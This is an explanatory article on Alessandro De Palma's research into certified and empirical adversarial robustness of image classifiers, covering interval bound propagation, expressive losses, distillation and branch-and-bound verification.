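# Alessandro De Palma on the limits and trade-offs of verified robustness

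## Verified and empirical robustness, and the gap between them

Alessandro De Palma is an assistant professor in data science at the London School of Economics. He earned his doctorate at Oxford, then was a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London and at Inria, the French national computer science institute, in Paris. According to his LSE staff page, *Dr Alessandro De Palma*, he works both on proving that neural networks have certain safety properties and on training networks to have them.

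The property is mostly robustness to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a neural network misclassifies after someone has altered it too slightly for a person to notice. This is a worry for anyone who wants to use a network in a car or a hospital. One can argue that a network resists such alterations either by trying hard to fool it and failing, or by proving mathematically that no small alteration will fool it. The two methods often give very different robustness figures for the same network.

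### Attacks and proofs

An image classifier takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows eight brightness steps up or down. The permitted images form the set $\mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$, where the norm is the largest change to any single value. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so the classification is correct when the margin is positive.

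Training works by pushing down a loss, a number that grows as the margin shrinks. For robustness, the loss that matters is the one at the worst permitted image:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(x, y) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $y$ is the correct class. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that computing this worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm for computing it stays fast as networks grow, so people approximate it from below or from above.

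An adversarial attack approximates the worst-case loss from below, since the loss at any permitted image cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a permitted image, computes which direction each pixel should move to raise the loss, takes a step that way, moves the result back into the permitted set if it has left, and repeats. If the network misclassifies the final image, it is not robust on that input. If the network classifies it correctly, the attack has failed, but another permitted image might still fool the network.

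Empirical robustness is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under particular attacks. For a fixed network and fixed images, this figure can only fall as people find better attacks. The standard suite is AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 adversarially trained models, describes it as an ensemble of four attacks that the field widely accepts as strong. Two are refinements of PGD with different objectives, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth uses random search and needs no gradients. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave lower figures than almost all the evaluations that defenders had originally published, because it found successful attacks they had missed. AutoAttack can also miss successful attacks. On the RobustBench leaderboard for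 CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, one model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack then lowered its score to 73.10%.

A verifier computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce under the permitted changes, and possibly others. The lowest margin in that set is at or below the true lowest margin, so using it in the loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If this lower bound on the margin is positive, the network classifies every permitted image correctly, and no future attack within the radius can change that. This is verified robustness, and the share of test inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy (called "verified robust accuracy" in the 2023 paper). If the bound is negative, the network may still be robust, because the outputs with negative margins may be ones it never produces. An incomplete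 verifier stops there, while a complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into easier cases, usually by branch-and-bound, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

For one network and one set of test images, then, the true share of robust inputs lies somewhere between the certified accuracy and the empirical one. (All of this concerns proofs that hold with certainty. A separate technique, randomised smoothing, gives guarantees that hold only with high probability, and De Palma's training papers leave it aside.)

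### Interval bound propagation on a small example

The cheapest over-approximation is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, one layer at a time. At the input, the limits are each pixel value minus and plus $\epsilon$. At a layer that takes weighted sums, the lowest possible result combines the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of the inputs with negative weights. At a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, one applies the ReLU to both limits. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, his only single-author paper on the subject discussed here, writes the lower limit at layer $j$ as

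$$\hat{l}^{\,j} = [W^j]_+\,\sigma(\hat{l}^{\,j-1}) + [W^j]_-\,\sigma(\hat{u}^{\,j-1}) + b^j$$

with $\sigma$ the ReLU, $\hat{u}$ the upper limits, $b^j$ a constant term, and $[W^j]_+$ and $[W^j]_-$ the positive and negative parts of the weights. The upper limit swaps $\hat{l}$ and $\hat{u}$.

The trouble is that IBP treats every value as free to reach its own limit regardless of the others. A network with a single input is enough to show the damage. Let $x$ be 0, let the attacker move it anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, and let the margin be

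$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first unit is active only when $x$ is positive and the second only when $x$ is negative, so their sum is $|x|$. The margin is therefore $1.5 - |x|$. Its minimum is 0.5, at either end of the range, so the network is robust.

Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so IBP bounds each ReLU within $[0, 1]$, and its lower bound on the margin is $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. The margin could only be that low if $x$ were 1 and $-1$ at once, but IBP does not account for the two units sharing an input. Because the bound is negative, IBP leaves the example undecided.

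The same example can be stated in terms of loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the classification flips when the loss passes $\log 2$, about 0.69. A weak attack that stops at $x = 0.5$ gives a loss of 0.31, while one that reaches the end of the range gives 0.47, the true worst case. IBP gives an upper bound of 0.97. The true worst case is below 0.69, so the classification never flips within the range, but the IBP bound is too loose to verify this.

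Another network has margin $0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over the same range. IBP again returns $-0.5$, but this network actually has that margin at $x = 1$, so it misclassifies that input. IBP therefore returns the same number for a robust network and a non-robust one, which means that failing to prove robustness does not show that an attack exists.

### The best attacked network against the best proved one

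People use "the gap" between empirical and verified robustness for two different quantities. The first is the difference, for a single network, between the share of inputs that survive attack and the share with a proof of robustness. It measures how much remains unknown about that network. The second is the difference between the best robustness any network has achieved against attacks and the best any network has achieved with proofs. Those two results come from different networks, trained in different ways, and the difference is closer to a measure of what a developer currently gives up by insisting on proof.

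De Palma and his co-authors opened the 2023 paper by comparing the then-record empirical and certified results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Empirical robustness was 57.70% at $\epsilon = 4/255$, while certified accuracy was 9.54% at $\epsilon = 1/255$. The two results are not directly comparable. The certified figure is for a version of the dataset shrunk to 64×64 pixels, which removes detail that a classifier could use. But it also covers changes only a quarter as large, which makes the task easier. These differences affect the gap in opposite directions, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which matters more.

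Both records have since improved. The losses in the 2023 paper raised the certified record on 64×64 ImageNet to 13.30%, and De Palma reached 14.12% in 2026, averaged over six training runs. This appears to be the current record. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports gains from a newer method on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller 200-class dataset, but has no ImageNet result. For empirical robustness, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, on the usual subset of 5,000 test images. This looks like the highest published figure, since the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's July 2026 survey range from about 26% to 64%.

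The gap is now 57 points, up from 48. The increase means little, though, because a third mismatch between the networks, their scale, has also grown. The 71.0% network has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images. The 14.12% result comes from CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

De Palma's paper contains a much closer comparison. He also trained a CNN-7 adversarially, on images altered by attacks, using the same 64×64 pictures and the same radius of 1/255. It scored 25.34% under AutoAttack, 11 points above the 14.12% certified. This probably understates the gap a little, since he chose the adversarially trained network to be a good teacher for distillation, not for its own robustness. Still, most of the 57-point gap disappears once the architecture, image size and radius match.

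On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best known empirical robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard is 73.71%. The highest certified accuracy in De Palma's survey of published results is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do. Both results use the same dataset and radius, so neither can explain the 33-point gap. However, the leaderboard network was trained with 300 million synthetic images, and De Palma notes that generated data improves SortNet as well, so the gap would be somewhat smaller in a fair comparison. In the 2026 paper he calls the gap between certified and empirical robustness "ever-present", which is a reasonable description on this evidence.

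### The gap inside a single network

For each benchmark, De Palma compared two networks of the same CNN-7 design, one from adversarial training and one from certified training, which includes computed bounds on the network's outputs in the loss. The certified training used an expressive loss, with the adversarially trained network as teacher. He attacked both networks with AutoAttack and ran a complete verifier on both, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so much computation that he compared certified accuracy on only the first 500 test images. For the networks from certified training, he also reports certified accuracy on the whole test set.

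| Benchmark and radius | Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified, first 500 images | Certified, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 73.26% | 1.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 70.71% | 64.4% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 41.62% | 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 36.80% | 35.8% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 34.17% | 17.4% | – |
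| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 32.30% | 32.6% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | adversarial | 25.34% | 0.0% | – |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | certified | 17.87% | 5.6% | 13.96% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two networks differ by less than three points under AutoAttack, but the verifier proved robustness on 322 of the 500 images for one network and on 6 for the other.

Certified accuracy in the 500-image column can differ substantially from certified accuracy on the whole test set. On TinyImageNet, the certified network has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the 500 images and 27.88% on the whole test set. The 32.6% exceeds the network's AutoAttack accuracy of 32.30%, which would be impossible on the same images, since no attack can succeed where a proof exists. On 64×64 ImageNet, certified accuracy is lower on the 500 images, at 5.6% against 13.96%. This gap is far larger than chance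 would produce in a random sample of 500, so the first 500 images are evidently harder than the rest. For CIFAR-10, the two certified columns agree to within a fraction of a point, so the contrast between 64.4% and 1.2% is reliable.

For the certified network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true share of robust inputs lies between 64.60% and 70.71%, so AutoAttack overstates this network's robustness by at most 6.11 points. For the adversarially trained network, the share lies between about 1% and 73.26%. The proofs therefore do not settle which network is more robust. The adversarially trained one scores about two and a half points higher under AutoAttack, but whether to believe that it is more robust depends on how much one trusts AutoAttack.

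There is some reason to trust it. A stronger attack corrected the figure for the leaderboard model mentioned earlier by only about two points. If corrections of that size are typical, most of the 72 points between attack and proof are images on which the network is robust but the verifier could not prove it. But this is an extrapolation from one model, and a two-point correction to the adversarially trained network alone would erase most of its lead. De Palma and colleagues raise this worry in general form in the 2023 paper, arguing that because past defences broke under stronger or different attacks, we need guarantees that do not depend on the attack.

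The small example illustrates why proofs are so scarce on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that attacks reach, where the margin was already 0.5. It does not penalise the $-0.5$ that IBP computes, but certified training does. Suppose certified training scales the output of both units by 0.7. The true lowest margin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the IBP bound rises from $-0.5$ to 0.1, so IBP, the verifier that needs the least compute, now succeeds. In a network with seven layers, the slack accumulates from one layer to the next, and if training never limited it, the verifier has to split the problem into more cases than it can check in 600 seconds.

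The adversarially trained network's 17.4% on TinyImageNet is an exception. Its training penalized large weights ten times as heavily as the training for 64×64 ImageNet, where the verifier proved nothing at the same radius. Smaller weights produce narrower intervals, so the heavier penalty is a plausible cause, although the datasets and training lengths also differ.

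## What certified training costs in accuracy and empirical robustness

In the margin example, scaling both units by 0.7 was enough for IBP to prove robustness. But a real network has to classify thousands of other images, and it may need those units at full strength to tell some of them apart. Networks that are easy to verify are therefore usually less accurate on unaltered images. In much of his work on training, De Palma tries to reduce this loss of accuracy.

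### Why training on bounds lowers accuracy

Suppose a weight $w$ multiplies the output of both units, so that the margin is $1.5 - w|x|$. Its true minimum over the range is $1.5 - w$, but the IBP bound is $1.5 - 2w$. At $w = 1$, a small cut in $w$ lowers the true worst-case loss by 0.38 times the cut and the IBP loss by 1.24 times the cut. On this image alone, both losses are lower at $w = 0$, where the network ignores its input, than at any positive $w$. Only the gradients from other images, where the units are useful, keep $w$ up. At $w = 1$, the gradient they have to offset is more than three times as large under the IBP loss as under the true worst-case loss.

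The effect on real networks is large. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best IBP-only network among the published results that De Palma collected has a standard accuracy of 68.06%, while methods that use IBP more sparingly reach about 80%. Its certified accuracy is also lower, at 56.18% against about 64%. Low standard accuracy limits certified accuracy because an image that the network misclassifies can't be certified.

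Linear relaxations such as CROWN can tighten the bound by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. The lines are functions of $x$, so the bound accounts for both units depending on the same $x$. In the example with $w = 1$, the upper lines are $0.5 + 0.5x$ for the first unit and $0.5 - 0.5x$ for the second. Their sum is 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

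But networks trained on tighter bounds often perform worse. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with several relaxations. At a radius of 0.3, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, IBP, the loosest relaxation they tried, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while CROWN, the tightest, gave only 70.2%. They also proved that a strictly tighter relaxation can never do worse with a perfect optimiser, so the problem must lie in the optimisation.

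One cause is that some of these losses are discontinuous in the weights. For a ReLU whose input may have either sign, CROWN uses zero as the linear lower bound if the input's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and otherwise uses the input itself. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range from $[-1.01, 1]$ to $[-1, 1.01]$, the lowest value that CROWN allows for the unit drops from 0 to $-1$. Training follows gradients, which do not reflect such jumps. The IBP loss is continuous and also changes less erratically with the weights.

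This obstacle may be temporary. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, propose smoothing the loss so that gradient methods can work with tight bounds. The paradox also has exceptions. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that the tightest of their relaxations gave the best results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

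### Expressive losses

In the 2023 paper, De Palma and colleagues stay with IBP and dilute it. They call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient $\alpha$, running from 0 to 1, moves the loss continuously upwards from the attack loss to the IBP loss, and never outside those two. They offer three simple recipes. Write $m_{\text{adv}}$ for the margin at the attacked image, $\underline{m}$ for the IBP bound on the margin, and $\ell$ for the loss as a function of the margin:

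$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC-IBP}} = \ell\big((1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\underline{m}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(m_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline{m})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Exp-IBP}} = \ell(m_{\text{adv}})^{1-\alpha}\;\ell(\underline{m})^{\alpha}$$

CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. (With more than two classes, CC-IBP averages the score difference for each rival class separately.)

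In the example, a good attack finds the margin of 0.5 and IBP returns $-0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, CC-IBP averages the margins to 0.25 and gives a loss of about 0.576. MTL-IBP gives 0.599 and Exp-IBP 0.568. All three exceed the true worst-case loss of 0.474, but by far less than the pure IBP loss of 0.974 does. With the weaker attack that stops at $x = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.313, MTL-IBP would closely match the true worst case at $\alpha = 0.24$.

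The $\alpha$ that brings the training loss closest to the true worst case often does not produce the best network, contrary to what earlier work had roughly assumed. De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five values of $\alpha$ at each radius and estimated the worst-case loss by running branch-and-bound on 100 held-out images. They judged each network by the sum of its standard loss and estimated worst-case loss. At 2/255 the best networks came from training losses above the estimate, and at 8/255 from losses below it. The 2/255 result is firmer because the estimate is itself an upper bound, so a loss above it is certainly too high, while a loss below it could still be close to the true value.

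Standard accuracy falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises. Certified accuracy under IBP mostly rises, but under a complete verifier it can rise and then fall, because a strong verifier can compensate for somewhat loose bounds and benefits little from tighter ones. The best trade-offs at 8/255 are near $\alpha = 0.5$ for all three losses. At 2/255, where branch-and-bound works better, they are near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP.

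Some of the accuracy that certified training appeared to lose was due to a badly chosen $\alpha$. On 64×64 ImageNet, De Palma later cut CC-IBP's $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.005, and standard accuracy rose from 19.62% to 25.94% and certified accuracy from 11.87% to 13.69%. He also widened one layer, but attributes the difference to $\alpha$. Like most people in this field, he tuned on the test images, so all these figures are probably slightly too high.

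De Palma and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that whether a loss is expressive matters more than its particular formula. The similar results of the three losses support this, as do those of SABR, an earlier method that applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image. SABR also fits the definition of expressive, and it did about as well once they tuned it carefully. But expressivity is not sufficient. An earlier group had used the MTL-IBP formula with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5 and certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 using IBP. With the same formula and $\alpha$, De Palma and colleagues certified 34.61%. They attribute the difference to the earlier group's stage-by-stage training and to their own choice of initialisation and regularisation.

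### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

De Palma's 2026 paper uses adversarially trained networks as teachers in distillation because they are more accurate than certified ones. The student network learns both to classify the training images and to imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer.

The student computes its features at an attacked image, along with IBP limits on those features. It then mixes the two with the same $\alpha$ as in CC-IBP, which gives a narrowed interval $[\underline{h}_i, \bar{h}_i]$ for each feature $i$. If $t_i$ is the teacher's feature on the unaltered image, the extra loss is

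$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\ (\bar{h}_i - t_i)^2\big\}$$

The student minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a fixed multiple of $\mathcal{R}$. It thus learns to produce, even under attack, roughly the features that the teacher produces without one. De Palma compared this with plain CC-IBP over six training runs each:

| Benchmark and radius | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
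|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

The gains are small but consistent, though at 8/255 only the gain in standard accuracy is statistically clear. The teacher's robustness is essential. With a teacher from ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 kept its standard accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below plain CC-IBP. In a preliminary test on TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a larger teacher, an 18-layer residual network that was more accurate and more robust than the CNN-7 teacher, and got a worse student. He had trained the residual network for only 30 epochs (passes through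 the data) instead of 100, and still hopes that larger teachers will help.

Comparison with the teachers also shows how much accuracy networks still lose when they are trained for certification. The table below gives standard accuracy for the best published IBP-only networks, the student from the first run, and its teacher.

| Benchmark and radius | IBP alone | Student | Teacher | Student's deficit |
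|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.06% | 81.55% | 88.23% | 6.68 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 55.13% | 78.16% | 23.03 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 43.78% | 47.18% | 3.40 points |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 15.96% | 28.17% | 40.30% | 12.13 points |

Expressive losses and distillation together have closed about two thirds of the gap between IBP-only training and the teacher at a radius of 2/255, but about a fifth at 8/255. A developer who wants robustness proofs at the larger radius currently has to accept a network that misclassifies 45% of unaltered images instead of 22%.

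### Whether ReLU networks hit a limit at 8/255

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen little since 2021, when IBP alone reached 34.97%; De Palma's student reaches 35.52%. SortNet, a specialised architecture, holds the record of 40.39%, with nearly the same standard accuracy as the student, 54.84%. De Palma writes that "ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this regime". SortNet does worse than the student at the smaller radii, certifying 56.94% at 2/255 against the student's 64.60%.

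SortNet has an advantage because its class scores cannot change by more than the pixels do, so a margin above $2\epsilon$ on the unaltered image is enough to prove robustness.

The theory gives little support to the idea that ReLU networks are fundamentally worse. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, which rules out an absolute barrier even for the loosest bounds. There could still be a practical barrier, since the network might be enormous or gradient descent might never find it. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more than those trained with IBP. If that difference is what holds certified accuracy down, the limit comes from IBP rather than ReLU.

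His own measurements support this. The student scores 36.80% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could add little more than a percentage point to its certified accuracy, which would not be enough to match SortNet's. Yet the teacher, a ReLU network of the same design, scores 41.62% under AutoAttack. If most of that robustness is real, CNN-7 can be about as robust as SortNet provably is, and the difficulty is in making it both robust and verifiable. The evidence shows a plateau for small ReLU networks whose training relies on IBP, so "fundamental" looks too strong for now.

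### Whether certified training must weaken empirical robustness

The students are also weaker than their teachers under attack, which fits the common view that certified training makes robustness easier to prove but reduces empirical robustness. De Bartolomeis and colleagues argued for this view most directly. They used AutoAttack to compare adversarial training with four certified methods, all of which train on bounds without attacks. The best certified method was less robust than adversarial training by up to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 on TinyImageNet. The exception was MNIST, where a certified method was more robust when the perturbation limit applied to each pixel separately.

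De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tuned certified training for empirical robustness instead of for proofs. They first addressed a known failure of single-step adversarial training. Running PGD for five or ten steps on every training image is slow, so people often take a single gradient step of full size. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate against single-step attacks but its accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero. A single step finds the worst image only if the loss is close to linear across the permitted set, and catastrophic overfitting is accompanied by a loss that has become strongly curved there. On an 18-layer residual network, the collapse came about midway through training at 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255.

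Adding a term that keeps the IBP intervals small can prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CNN-7 at 8/255, training with a single-step attack alone produced a network with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best published network from an expressive loss scored 36.50%. However, adding the term does not work reliably for every loss. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255 in a setting where the single-step baseline had avoided it.

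Much of the trouble comes from depth, because IBP intervals tend to widen at every layer. Before training at 24/255, the average IBP loss was about $10^4$ for a five-layer network, $9 \times 10^5$ for CNN-7 and $2 \times 10^{16}$ for an 18-layer network. MTL-IBP adds a multiple of the IBP loss to the training loss, so either the training loss explodes or $\alpha$ must be so small that the bound hardly matters later in training. Exp-IBP raises the IBP loss to a small power, and $2 \times 10^{16}$ to the power 0.02 is only about 2. Even so, Exp-IBP did best on the shallowest network, where it matched ten-step adversarial training at 24/255. On the 18-layer network it was about two points behind.

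With CNN-7 and a longer training schedule of 160 epochs, De Palma and colleagues obtained these accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| Exp-IBP, single-step attack | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| Adversarial, ten steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
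| Adversarial, five steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| Adversarial, single step with noise | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP training, which uses no attacks, gave better empirical robustness than ten-step adversarial training. This refutes the claim that certified training always weakens empirical robustness. I would not conclude much more from it, because a network that gives the same answer for every image scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and no attack can lower that. At this radius, a network can do fairly well under attack by ignoring most of its input, and IBP training pushes networks towards this. The IBP network's standard accuracy was only 23.51%, against 39.99% for the ten-step one. With a shorter schedule, the adversarial baseline had reached 16.03% accuracy under attack, which cuts IBP's lead from 1.6 points to 0.7.

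On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, IBP did clearly worse, with a standard accuracy of 7.29% against 23.56%. The authors attribute this to the larger number of classes. They conclude that certified training has potential as an empirical defence, but stress "the severe limitations of current techniques on harder datasets".

These results conflict less with those of De Bartolomeis and colleagues than they first appear to. The main CIFAR-10 comparison in the earlier paper was at 2/255, where nobody has shown certified training to do better. De Palma and colleagues criticise the paper for using different schedules and optimisers for different methods, and for its weak adversarial baseline, which scored 30.2% at 8/255, but a stronger baseline would only have widened adversarial training's lead at small radii. The two papers disagree mainly about large radii. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found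 that the disadvantage of certified training grew with the radius, whereas in the later study IBP overtook adversarial training as the radius grew. Both findings can be right, because De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested this mainly with a relaxation that is tighter than IBP but becomes loose at large radii, and with a limit on the total size of the change instead of on each pixel.

At 8/255, the outcome depends mostly on what $\alpha$ is tuned for. Exp-IBP with $\alpha = 0.005$ reached 76.30% standard accuracy and 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, but IBP certified none of the images. The 2023 version, tuned for certification with a much larger $\alpha$, reached 53.97% standard and 35.04% certified accuracy.

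## How far complete verification scales

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. IBP leaves the margin example undecided, but a complete verifier proves it robust after one split.

### Branch-and-bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, describe how such a verifier works. It keeps a list of cases, which at first holds only one, the whole set of permitted images. It then repeats these steps:

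1. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each new case. If the bound is positive, drop the case.
2. Evaluate the network at a permitted image that the bound computation suggests. If the margin there is negative, the image is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Take the remaining case with the lowest bound and pick a ReLU whose input could still have either sign. Replace the case with two new ones. In one the input is at least zero and the unit passes it on, and in the other the input is at most zero and the unit outputs zero.

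If the list becomes empty, the network is robust on that image. The bounds improve during the search because a ReLU with a known sign is linear and needs no approximation. Once every sign is known, the bound can be exact, so the search always ends.

In the example, the margin is $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the IBP bound is $-0.5$. Splitting on the sign of $x$ gives two cases. If $x \ge 0$, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so IBP gives $1.5 - 1 - 0 = 0.5$. If $x \le 0$, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so the bound is again 0.5. Both bounds are positive, which proves robustness. IBP also returned $-0.5$ for the other small network, with margin $0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but in that case the second step can find the counterexample at $x = 1$.

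One split was enough because the two units share an input. In general, each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so $k$ of them can produce $2^k$. Thirty undecided units can produce about a billion cases, and the networks in the 2021 paper have between 3,172 and 49,411 units.

### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why by turning logical formulas into networks. A formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem, called 3-SAT, is to find values that satisfy all of them. With true written as 1 and false as 0, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c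 - a - b)$ is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. One such unit per clause can check the formula, and two more per variable can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on 3-SAT, which no known algorithm is.

This result concerns the worst case over all networks and does not imply that any particular image classifier is hard to verify. On a network with 6,756 units, the verifier in the 2021 paper needed 368 cases on average, far fewer than $2^{6756}$. But the result does mean that nobody should expect one method to be fast on every network, and that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

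### Tight bounds and fast bounds

Branch-and-bound spends most of its time computing bounds. A common relaxation encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle. If the unit's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the triangle's (input, output) corners are $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Finding the lowest margin consistent with all the triangles is a linear program. Gurobi, a commercial solver, can solve it exactly, but slowly.

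Lagrangian decomposition cuts this linear program into one small problem per layer. The values $z_k$ that enter the ReLUs of layer $k$ appear in two neighbouring problems, so each problem gets its own copy, $z_k^A$ and $z_k^B$. The copies ought to agree. Instead of enforcing this, the method puts a price $\rho_k$ on the difference between them:

$$q(\rho) = \min\Big[\,m + \sum_k \rho_k^\top\big(z_k^B - z_k^A\big)\Big]$$

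Here $m$ is the margin. When the copies agree, the sum is zero, so the true lowest margin is always among the candidates and $q(\rho)$ cannot exceed it. Any $\rho$ therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the solver can stop improving $\rho$ at any point.

In the margin example, the two units receive $x$ and $-x$. With both multipliers at zero, $q = -0.5$, which is the IBP bound. If both are raised to $r$, the $A$ copies contribute $-rx + rx = 0$. Only three corners matter for each unit, and they contribute $-r$, $0$ and $r - 1$. For $r \le 0.5$ the lowest of these is $r - 1$, so $q = 1.5 + 2(r - 1) = 2r - 0.5$. At $r = 0.5$ the bound reaches the true minimum of 0.5 without any split. A solver could stop as soon as $r$ exceeds 0.25, because a positive bound is enough for the proof.

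Checking three corners per unit is easy to do in parallel, and the rest of the work consists of the same matrix operations as running the network. A single graphics processor can handle several hundred of these linear programs at once. De Palma and colleagues compared bounding methods inside the same branch-and-bound verifier, on 100 CIFAR-10 properties of a network with 6,244 units and with a limit of one hour each:

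| Bounding method | Average number of cases | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass linear bounds (CROWN and a similar method) | 736,415 | 3,043 s | 84% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 80,704 | 499 s | 10% |
| Exact solution with Gurobi | 2,737 | 1,237 s | 17% |

Gurobi's tighter bounds meant it needed about a thirtieth as many cases as Lagrangian decomposition, but each case took about 70 times as long. The one-pass bounds took slightly less time per case than decomposition but were too loose to finish most properties. Gurobi was slower partly because it ran on six processor cores, while the other methods ran on a graphics card.

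BaDNB, the complete verifier in the 2021 paper, also chooses its splits more carefully. It scores the undecided units with a rough formula, shortlists up to two per layer, and computes quick bounds for both halves of each candidate split. It then takes the split whose worse half has the highest bound. On the 6,756-unit network, this rule alone cut the average time from 234 seconds to 32.

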